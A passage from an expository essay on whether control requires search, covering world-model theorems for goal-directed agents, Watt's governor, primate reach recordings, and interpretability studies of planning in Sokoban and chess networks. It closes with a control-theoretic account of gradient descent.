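Every agent also failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovery still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the recovery to work.

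But these agents chose their actions by planning with a model they had learned. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of agents that have one, but we can infer little from it about agents trained without one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides evidence about such agents. It uses their Q-values, which are learned estimates of how well each action will do, and not their choices alone. Its test case is a simulated arm trained to reach just four target positions. The model extracted from the Q-values was accurate enough to train a nearly optimal new policy on three tasks, and agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate models.

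### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem requires a depth of more than one, and Theorem 2 shows why. It covers an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, but that may be useless for longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the only bounds this agent's policy places on any transition probability are the trivial ones, 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and it pushes when asked to have the door open at the next step. Pushing would be optimal if it worked 90% of the time and pulling worked 10%, but also if pushing worked 2% of the time and pulling worked 1%. If both actions were equally likely to work, either choice would be optimal, whatever the probability. The proof uses this last case because an environment in which all actions have the same effects is compatible with any choices the agent makes.

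However, the robot's choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to open the door as pulling. With more goals, its choices can also rank actions it does not take. Suppose it can also kick the door, and that it pulls when asked to have the door closed at the next step. Pulling must then be the action least likely to open the door. So when the goal is an open door, kicking ranks at least as high as pulling and no higher than pushing, although the robot neither kicks nor pulls for that goal. Observing a single feedback law could not settle this kind of question in the earlier example of a controller that moves halfway to zero.

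Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information a policy for a single goal contains. Their observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward. With S states and A actions, the observer gains exactly S log₂ A bits about the environment. The reward must depend only on the state and must not be the same everywhere, but it can accumulate over one step, many steps or an unlimited time. (For a single step, every state must be a possible starting point.)

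The proof uses a symmetry in which swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. With A actions and S states, each of the A^S policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, learning the optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An optimal policy can therefore rule out the vast majority of environments without determining any of these probabilities.

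The result for immediate goals also bears on Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem only shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator minimising the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it would be odd to call it a model. Nayebi likewise points out that trivial policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over several steps.

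### Random choices and average competence

A deterministic agent has to commit to one side of each bet, but many trained agents choose actions at random with certain probabilities. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every either-or goal can succeed at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices contain no information about the door. Cifuentes rules out this case by requiring δ to be below one half, and then recovers the transition probabilities from randomised policies too.

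Nayebi also allows random choices, but he replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the either-or goals. He first calculates how much a wrong bet reduces success. At k = 2, the better bet on the sticky door wins with probability 0.678 and the worse one with probability 0.322. If the robot makes the worse bet with probability w, it loses about 0.52w of the best achievable success. A low failure rate therefore limits how often the robot can bet wrongly, except near the switch, where both bets are about equally good.

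The observer then adds up the robot's probabilities of raising its right arm at each k from 0 to 10. An optimal robot raises it only at k = 0 and k = 1, so the sum is 2, and subtracting a half and dividing by ten gives 0.15 as before. If the robot instead bets wrongly a tenth of the time at every k, the sum is 2.7 and the estimate is 0.22.

Nayebi bounds the average error over all transitions. With one convenient choice of the constants in his theorem, it is at most about

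1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts and δ̄ is the average failure rate. The assumption is much more realistic than competence at every goal, but the conclusion is weaker. The second term does not shrink as goals get longer, because a low average leaves room for complete failure on a few goals. The estimates can also be badly wrong for particular transitions as long as they are good on average.

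### When the agent cannot see the state

The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes removes this assumption but still defines goals in terms of the true state, and he acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive. Even a blind robot can be optimal at the sticky-door goal. After its first action it can move at random, and with no time limit it will eventually push the door ten times. Only the initial bet requires skill, and the robot may never find out that it succeeded. If the goals concerned only what the robot could observe, a completely blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door.

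Nayebi therefore has the agent bet on whether it will observe a certain result when the environment carries out a fixed sequence of actions. Simple yes-or-no bets reveal only whether the result is more or less likely than not. For example, if a hidden coin has landed heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9, the best bet is heads in both cases. Nayebi proves that even optimal answers to all such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined.

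Offering a lottery as the alternative solves this problem. With ten lotteries, the chances of winning can run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. An optimal agent then prefers betting on heads to six of the lotteries if the probability of heads is 0.6, and to nine if it is 0.9. With K lotteries, the mean squared error in the probability inferred from an optimal agent's choices is at most 1/(4K²), so the typical error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05.

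Bets of this kind also constrain the agent's memory. Suppose two different histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories will bet the same way and do badly after at least one of them. Low average failure therefore requires the memory to distinguish such histories. This conclusion is about the inside of the agent, but it only concerns which histories lead to different internal states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no explicit goal, so any information about the environment has to be in their memory of past events.

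### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places interventions and counterfactuals on different levels of causal knowledge. "What would happen if the robot pushed the door?" is a question about an intervention, which means setting an action and seeing what follows. "What would have happened if it had pushed, given that it pulled and the door stayed shut?" is about a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it keeps the circumstances of one case fixed and changes only the action.

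Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities answer the first question, provided that the agent's choosing an action has the same effect as setting that action from outside. They do not in general answer the second. He proves this with two environments, which one can picture as machines, each with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden fair coin. In the first machine, heads lights the lamp after either button. In the second, heads lights the lamp after button A, and tails lights it after button B.

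Suppose two machines each have a lamp and two buttons, A and B, and toss a hidden coin before each press. On the first machine, either button lights the lamp if the coin lands heads. On the second, A lights it on heads and B lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time on both machines, so an agent has the same probability of success at every goal on either machine. If someone presses A and the lamp lights, pressing B instead would also have lit it on the first machine but not on the second. Nobody can press both buttons on the same toss, so no amount of experience with either machine reveals whether B would have lit the lamp. The problem disappears if each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

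This limit does little to weaken the claim that control is hidden search. A search over actions needs the probable results of each action before acting, and these are interventional. Choosing between A and B does not require knowing what B would have done on a toss that has already happened. The strict counterfactual matters for judging a past action, for example when investigators ask whether a missile would have hit its target in the same gust of wind if it had turned the other way.

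### What the theorems leave open

Most feedback controllers fall outside these theorems. A thermostat with a dial does take a goal as an input, the target temperature. But the same on-off law works in a draughty house and in a well-insulated one, so it contains no information about how quickly the heater warms the room. With two states, "cold" and "warm", and two actions, the calculation by Harwood and colleagues gives two bits. An observer can use these bits to infer which action is better in each state, but only if they already know that the thermostat is optimal. In the earlier example of a heater altered to cool the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so the same inference gives the wrong answer.

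More capable agents are usually competent at some things and not at others. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that can carry out a limited set of instructions must have a partial world model covering the situations and actions relevant to them. A robot arm that can reliably pick up a block within reach needs predictions about that situation, but not about grasping from across the room. Observers can easily misread an agent where it is not competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that they can then construct a different model of the environment in which the agent's policy would count as competent. This resembles the freedom to invent a score for any feedback law, except that the observer invents a model of the plant instead of a score.

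The theorem is more useful as a statement of what competence at the sticky-door goal requires than as a way to estimate the probability that the door opens. To check that an agent is competent at this goal, an observer would have to let it try, and could then estimate the probability just by counting how often the door opens.

Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A look-up table like the one Altair describes, listing the right first action for every k, would pass the observer's test and yield the same estimate of 0.15. In this procedure, the observer does the searching, by trying different values of k.

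In practice, a table covering all goals would be impossibly large, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A capable agent must therefore compute its answers, but it does not have to evaluate both sides of a bet. The robot could store the number 0.2, multiply it by the number of pushes, and raise its left arm whenever k is at least the result. For ten pushes, this gives the right bet at every k. The robot would have a correct model of the door and act on it, but it would only compare k with 2, much as a thermostat compares two temperatures.

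## Whether the mechanism inside a controller compares actions

The robot that multiplies 0.2 by the number of pushes makes the right bet without evaluating the other. Another robot might calculate the chance of winning each bet, 0.678 and 0.322 at k = 2, and raise the arm that corresponds to the larger number. The two robots would behave identically, but only the second compares its actions.

A controller's ranking of its actions is a fact about its mechanism, not just an analyst's description, if the mechanism meets three requirements. While choosing, the controller must have separate internal states for at least two actions, including one it does not take. It must also have an evaluation of each, a quantity that tends to be higher for better actions. Finally, the evaluations must affect the choice, so that raising the rejected action's evaluation far enough would make the controller take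 that action. The robot that calculates both chances raises its other arm if an engineer overwrites 0.322 with 0.9. The robot that multiplies has no such number, and changing its stored 0.2 only moves the threshold at which it switches arms.

### Why the evaluations must affect the choice

The causal requirement comes from an old dispute about when a physical object carries out a computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Schweizer describes the awkward consequence that if some mapping exists between almost any complex object and almost any computation, then buckets of water, microwave ovens and perhaps stones carry out whatever computation supposedly explains the mind.

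The same labeling would make a stone count as searching. Suppose a stone warms in the sun for three seconds. We could label its temperature in the first second "'on' scores 5", in the next "'off' scores 0", and in the last "choose 'on'". Under these labels, the stone has gone through every step of the search that one can attribute to a thermostat at 65°F, including a state for the rejected action and its score.

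Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation, the relation between a formal computation and the physical system that carries it out. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, lists two of the constraints Chalmers adds. The object's state transitions must be reliable and support counterfactuals, and its causal structure must mirror all the transitions the automaton could make, not just those in a single run, which are all that Putnam's rock matches.

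The stone does not count as a search for this reason. In a real search, if "off" had scored 8, the output would have been "off". But no change to the stone in the middle second amounts to giving "off" a higher score, because warming the stone then only makes it a little warmer a second later, however we label its states.

Mark Bishop defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. He is arguing against the view that computation could explain conscious experience, and in that context it is fair to ask why transitions a machine never makes should affect what it feels. One can accept his result about traces without accepting that the stone compares actions. A trace contains some scores and a winner, but a system compares actions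 only if it selects the winner because of the scores, so that different scores could have produced a different winner.

### The centrifugal governor

James Watt's governor, which he fitted to steam engines in the 1780s, is a good test case because all its working parts are visible. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the throttle valve, which reduces the flow of steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

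The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists with *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction to the valve, makes the correction and starts again. Each stage passes a representation to the next. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor has no such stages. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously influence each other, and he thought it a mistake to call either a representation. As Tonneau recounts, he used the governor to suggest that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer.

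Van Gelder's argument relies partly on the mechanics. If the spindle turns at a steady rate ω, light arms of length l that hang from its axis settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 0.4 metres long settle at about 60° when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second (67 turns a minute) and at about 67° when it turns at 8. But this correspondence holds only once the arms have settled. While the speed is changing, they lag behind it or overshoot, so van Gelder held that the relation between angle and speed is too intricate for one simply to stand for the other.

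William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. To check this, one can hold the arms at 67° while the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, and the valve will close as far as it would at 8. The angle can lag behind the speed and still represent it, just as a fuel gauge that takes a few seconds to settle still represents the level in the tank. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may be right on one point.

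Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, but this does not make the governor a search. The angle does not represent how good it would be to open the valve by a given amount. It has one value at a time, which the linkage converts into one valve opening. When the arms are at 60°, nothing in the governor corresponds to the opening that would go with 67°, or to what the engine would do if the valve opened that far.

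The governor supports a kind of counterfactual that the stone does not, since it would have closed the valve further if the engine had been running faster. But that counterfactual is about what the governor would do at another speed. Comparing actions requires that the score of one valve opening at the present speed can be changed without changing the scores of the others. An analyst can write down such scores, as for any feedback law, but no adjustment to the governor corresponds to raising the score of a single rejected opening. Heavier balls or a bent linkage would change the rule that sets the opening from the speed.

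A more interesting attempt to find a ranking uses the physics of the arms. At a constant spindle speed, they settle at the angle where the quantity

V(θ) = −mgl cos θ − ½mω²l² sin² θ

is lowest, where m is the mass of a ball. Nobody has invented this score to fit the outcome, because it comes from the forces on the balls. However, those forces depend only on the slope of V at the angle the arms have now. Arms at 50° move outwards because V falls in that direction, and the value of V at 70° has no effect on them until they get there. The arms therefore reach the lowest point without any part of the governor holding the values of V for two angles at once.

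### Recordings from monkeys preparing to reach

In traditional models of movement, the brain chooses a target and then works out the movement. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* contrasts these models with recordings that show the brain preparing several movements before it chooses. The best-known recordings come from Paul Cisek and John Kalaska's 2005 study of the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements.

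*Should I stay or should I go?* summarises an experiment in which a monkey saw two possible targets in opposite directions and had to remember them during a delay. A colour cue then identified the correct one. Soon after the two targets appeared, activity in the premotor cortex specified both directions simultaneously. After the colour cue, activity for the correct direction grew stronger and activity for the other faded.

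This looks like a controller with separate states for two actions, one of which it does not take. It is weaker evidence that the monkey evaluated the actions, because the monkey could pick the correct reach from the colour cue without comparing the two. Cisek and Kalaska also only recorded the activity, so their data cannot show whether strengthening the activity for the rejected direction would have changed the reach.

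Averaging over trials can also make it look as if a monkey prepared two reaches at once when it prepared only one on each trial. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when the monkey plans to reach left and 10 times when it plans to reach right, and another neuron does the reverse. If the monkey plans a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the other half, both neurons average 25, as they might if it half-prepared both reaches on every trial. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record many neurons at once during each trial.

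Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found only one plan at a time. After seeing the two targets, their monkeys settled on one and quickly switched if later information required it. On this account, the monkey prepares an action and corrects it, and need not keep a second one ready for comparison.

Other recordings better fit the idea that the brain represents several possible actions. Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, gave monkeys noisy information about a target's location. When uncertainty was greater, premotor neurons represented unlikely reach directions more strongly and continued to do so during the movement.

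*Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* (Wang, Montanède and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest thing to an evaluation. Monkeys saw a checkerboard of two colours and had to reach to the target that matched the more common colour. Either the targets or the checkerboard could appear first. Once both were visible, premotor activity varied with the strength of the evidence for each reach. When the monkeys had seen only the checkerboard, and so could not yet connect a colour to a direction, very few neurons responded to the balance of colours. The graded signal therefore concerned actions rather than colours. However, this is a correlation between neural activity and choice, and the causal requirement calls for an intervention.

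Some psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that action requires a comparison of values. In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig model a habit as a set of strengths, one for each action in each situation. Every time the animal acts, the strength of the chosen action moves a fraction of the way towards 1 and the strengths of the others move towards 0. If the fraction is a tenth, pressing a lever for food ten times in a row raises the strength of pressing from 0 to about 0.65. Reward does not enter the calculation, so the strength stays at about 0.65 even if an experimenter then makes the food worthless.

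This model is a borderline case because it has separate states for actions not taken, and these states affect the choice, but they measure how often the animal has repeated each action, not how good the action is. A habit of this kind therefore selects among actions without evaluating them. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig also include a goal-directed system that computes values and shares control of behaviour with the habit system.

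Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They argue that an animal can learn directly what to do without first computing what each option is worth, and that neural signals that seem to encode value often have other explanations. They mainly dispute that the brain assigns values on a common scale, such as three units for an apple and two for an orange. A brain without such values could still compare two reaches by the relative strength of the evidence for each, so their argument does not conflict with what Wang and colleagues found. It does imply that an animal's sensible choices are poor evidence that it compared its options.

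### Sokoban agents without a built-in planner

Researchers can alter any part of an artificial neural network and rerun it in the same situation, which makes the causal requirement much easier to test. Several groups have run such tests on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

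In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network performed about as well as agents that had both. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested planning but did not show what the network computed in that time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of a network of this type. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from that activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the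 board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

As the network computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some examples, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five steps, the routes became steadily better predictions of what the player would later do.

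In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they then added activity to the network that marked the short route as unused and pointed the first step along the long one. When they edited the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and a box took the long route to its target in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

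These interventions show that the internal plan guides the player's actions, but not that the network compares plans. The edits suppressed one route and started the other, which could have worked equally well on a network that holds only one plan at a time. The replacement of blocked routes is better evidence that the network evaluates plans, but that evidence consists of selected examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provide the missing evidence in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied another network with the same architecture and could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which works like a map of the board, and 59 of them hold planned movements. For example, high activity on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous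 step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

The network's learned connections extend a planned route one square at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along any route that runs into them and weakens it, so that an alternative can grow. In one level, a route heading back from the target went straight on at a junction, because the connections for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, and reached a wall. The negative activity spread back to the junction, and the network began extending the route in the other direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

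Backtracking of this kind tries routes one at a time, but the network can also represent two at once. In a level with two equally good ways to push a box to its target, down then right or right then down, both routes appeared in the channels almost immediately. Connections between the channels made each direction suppress the other, and within two steps only the slightly stronger route remained. After the researchers removed these connections, both routes stayed active.

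A further experiment shows that the network was comparing how strong each route's activity was when it reached the target. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn. Both routes reached the target, but the left one had stronger activity, so the network chose it although it was longer. When they put the left route further from completion, leaving three squares undrawn there and two on the right, the network chose the right route.

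This network meets all three requirements, at least in levels like these. It has separate states for two routes, the strength of each route depends on whether it connects a box to a target, and the stronger route suppresses the other. Although training penalised every step, the strengths do not measure the length of a route. Short routes usually win because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the evidence that it compares routes is stronger than the evidence that it explicitly represents an objective.

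Four more networks, trained separately, showed the same suppression between directions. All five share one architecture, though, and some of their behaviour remains unexplained, such as what determines when they switch from one box to another.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search program. The search program compares moves by design, so what the network does without it is more interesting. Given a position, the network computes a number for every legal move and converts these numbers into probabilities.

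A network with this kind of output always computes a separate number for each move, including those it does not play, and it plays the move with the largest number. It is less clear whether these numbers are evaluations. During training, the network learns to imitate how often the search program visited each move, so a number could reflect only how often the program visited such moves in similar-looking positions. A number is more plausibly an evaluation if it depends on what the move would lead to.

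In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the mechanism inside the network compares actions in some positions. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered board into the network's run on the original.

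Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Among squares outside both the winning line and the alteration, the largest effect was, on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy. These results show that the network uses information about a later move when it chooses the first. But the experiments followed only the winning line in each puzzle, so they could not show whether the network examined alternatives.

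Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two promising lines. Disrupting the square of the third move on one line often raised the probability of the first move on the other. Part of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability leaves more for the rest. Still, the result shows that each first move gets support from its own continuation, and that losing this support can change which move has the higher probability. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

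*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the computation behind individual moves in more detail. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, a different queen capture 26.1% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers suppressed internal features one at a time and used the effects on each move to reconstruct a separate pathway for each of the three. The pathway for the checkmate included the support of a white bishop and the squares that a black rook defended. They traced the network's failure to favor the checkmate to an excessive weight on defensive duties around another pawn. Across many positions, they report, the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel.

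The causal requirement matters most when a network contains a correct evaluation that does not determine its choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the chess network ranked the correct move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The network still showed evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, including causal effects from the square of the third move. In 68.3% of them, it replaced the correct move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

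Another output of the network predicts the result of the game from a given position. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after each move, it rated the correct move above the network's choice in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network doesn't use this evaluation when it picks a move on its own, but the external search program does, and with enough search the full engine finds the correct moves. Weakening the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats also recovered 71.7% of the correct moves, which suggests that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead.

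Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and turned 9,696 of their written deliberations into trees of moves and replies. They then used two formulas to predict each choice from its tree. For every model, a formula that scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move predicted the choices better than one that also used the later replies. Where the two disagreed, the first alone was right 1,236 times and the second alone 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the deliberations also suggested that the models chose short-sightedly.

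Formulas that used the models' written lists of candidate moves predicted their choices better than a formula that scored every legal move. Models that considered more first moves also won more games. The models therefore appear to compare their immediate options, while much of the deeper analysis they write out has little effect on what they play.

If "control is search" means that the mechanism inside a controller compares actions, it is true of some controllers and false of others. The governor is a counterexample to the general claim, because it regulates an engine without any internal state for the valve openings it does not produce. The Sokoban networks show that a controller can compare actions even if nobody has built a planner into it.

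## Search algorithms as feedback loops

The claim that search reduces to control treats every search as a controller of its own progress. Gradient descent, an algorithm for finding the lowest point of a function, is its best case, and variants of it train most neural networks. At each step the algorithm measures the gradient, which is the slope of the function at the current candidate x, and moves x downhill in proportion to it:

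x_next = x − α f′(x).

The step size α is a positive number that the user chooses.

The hill climber described earlier reacts to its scores in much the same way, but it was unclear which part of its run corresponds to the room that a thermostat heats. For gradient descent and related methods, *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (Hu and Lessard, 2017) treats the gradient function as the plant, the counterpart of the room, and the algorithm as the controller. The controller sends the plant a candidate, the plant returns the slope at that point, and the controller has to bring the slope to zero. The slope can serve as the error because it is zero at the minimum, wherever that is.

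The function f(x) = (L/2)(x − x*)² has curvature L and its minimum at x*. If L = 10 and x* = 7, the gradient is 10(x − 7), or ten times the distance from the minimum. Subtracting 7 from both sides of the update rule shows that each step multiplies this distance by 1 − αL. If the algorithm starts at x = 15, the distance starts at 8 and changes as follows.

| Step size α | Factor 1 − αL | Distance from the minimum |
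|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 |

The smallest step size approaches the minimum from one side. The middle step size overshoots every time but still converges. With the largest, each overshoot is bigger than the error being corrected, like someone in a shower who keeps turning the tap too far. A constant step size converges only if it lies between 0 and 2/L, which is 0.2 here.

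The loop also corrects disturbances. If someone overwrites x with 100 during a run with α = 0.05, the distance jumps to 93 and then halves at each step as before.

If the step size varies, a loop can benefit from steps above the limit, even when they move it further from the minimum. Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* (2023) reports that the mathematician Benjamin Grimmer found repeating cycles of steps in which one step is very large. In a cycle of three, the large step has a length of 4.9, in units where constant steps must stay below 2. This corresponds to a step size of 0.49 in the example. With a step of 0.15 before and after it, the distance goes from 8 to −4, then 15.6, then −7.8, so the cycle gains very little. But on a flatter function with a curvature of 1, the same cycle cuts the distance to 37% of its starting value, while three steps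 of 0.15 cut it only to 61%. Grimmer's longest cycle, of 127 steps, reaches the minimum nearly three times as fast as constant small steps.

### Why the loop needs an integrator

In gradient descent, the candidate x is a running total of corrections. Control engineers call a component that accumulates its input an integrator, and Hu and Lessard describe gradient descent as pure integral control.

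Without the running total, the rule would be x_next = −0.05 f′(x). Starting from 0, x moves to 3.5, 1.75 and 2.63, and eventually settles at 2.33, only a third of the way to the minimum at 7. The rule is stable, but it cannot keep x at 7, because the gradient there is zero and the next step would return x to 0. The textbook feedback loop falls short in the same way, settling at G/(1 + G) times its reference, which is one third here because G is 0.5. An integrator keeps its total when the gradient reaches zero, so x can stay at 7 or at any other minimum. Lessard and Seiler (2019) therefore require every algorithm they study in *Direct Synthesis of Iterative Algorithms With Bounds on Achievable Worst-Case Convergence Rate* to contain an integrator.

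### Momentum and stability proofs

Most functions are steeper in some directions than in others. *A Tutorial on a Lyapunov-Based Approach to the Analysis of Iterative Optimization* (Van Scoy and Lessard, 2023) uses the example u² + 10v², which has a curvature of 2 along u and 20 along v. A step size that suits v is too small for u. With the best constant step size, about 0.09, each step multiplies the error by 0.82 along u and by −0.82 along v. Reducing the error by a factor of a million then takes about 69 steps.

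Momentum methods use earlier steps to converge faster. The heavy-ball method adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new one. Hu and Lessard show that this amounts to combining the integrator with a lag compensator, a standard component that strengthens slow signals and weakens fast ones. With β = 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way has ten times its usual effect, while one that reverses at every step has about half. The method therefore speeds up along u, where progress is slow and steady, and damps the oscillation along v. With the best settings for this function, its convergence rate implies about 21 steps for the same millionfold reduction.

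This speed makes the method less robust. It can fail to converge on functions that are strongly convex (curving upward by at least a certain amount everywhere) but not quadratic. Hu and Lessard relate this to the way a lag compensator can make a control loop less tolerant of changes in the plant. Nesterov's method, another momentum method, adds a term that responds to the change in the gradient since the last step. Engineers call this derivative control and use it to make loops more robust. The method needs about 31 steps in the example, but with suitable settings it is guaranteed to converge on every strongly convex function whose curvature has a known upper limit.

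Hu and Lessard explain behaviour that optimization researchers had already discovered, which is fairly weak evidence that the control view is useful. Lessard and Seiler use it to prove something new. They assume we know only how a function's gradient at each point relates to the direction and distance of the minimum, with m and L as the lower and upper limits on its steepness. Under this assumption, gradient descent with a step size of 2/(L + m) has the best guaranteed rate of any linear algorithm with a finite memory, however many past gradients the algorithm remembers. Momentum helps only if we know more about the function, such as how the gradients at any two points are related.

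The control view also turns proofs of convergence into proofs of stability. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. The squared distance from the minimum works in the first example. With α = 0.15 it falls to a quarter of its value at each step, even though x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. Momentum can carry x away from the minimum for a while, so the proof then needs a function that also depends on earlier candidates. Van Scoy and Lessard show how a computer can find such a function by solving a convex optimization problem.

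They use the same approach to bound an algorithm's sensitivity to noise. In the first example, step sizes of 0.05 and 0.15 both halve the distance to the minimum at each step when the gradient is measured exactly. If every measurement contains some random error, the algorithm's typical distance from the minimum after it has settled is three times as large with 0.15, because tripling the step size also triples the effect of each error.

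### Internal models

Miller, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms*, give a general account of what such a loop must contain. They study linear algorithms that use gradients to minimise a sum of functions, possibly over a network that delays or distorts the signals. They prove that an algorithm converges on every strongly convex problem in a given class if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the loop must be robustly stable: when the minimum is at zero, it settles there from any starting point and for every function in the class. Second, the loop must be able to rest at the minimum wherever it lies, which they express as a set of linear equations.

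Both conditions are necessary. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 fails the first because it is unstable, even though it can rest at 7. The rule without a running total is stable but cannot rest at 7, so it fails the second.

Miller and colleagues then show that, under some technical assumptions, every algorithm that meets both conditions splits into an internal model, which depends only on the network, and a core controller, which contains the algorithm's adjustable parameters. When the algorithm has direct access to the gradients, the internal model is an integrator. For gradient descent, the core only multiplies the gradient by −α. More elaborate algorithms, such as the Chambolle–Pock method used in image processing, have the same integrator and a core with some memory of its own. An engineer who needs an algorithm for a network with delays can therefore work out the internal model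 first and then look only for a suitable core.

The term comes from the internal model principle, which control theorists developed in the 1970s. The principle states that a controller that completely cancels a persistent disturbance must contain a model of what generates it. Here the disturbance is the unknown position of the minimum, which is constant. An integrator can serve as the model because it keeps a running total, which also stays constant when there is no input. This model is far simpler than the world models discussed earlier, since it contains no information about what score any particular candidate would get.

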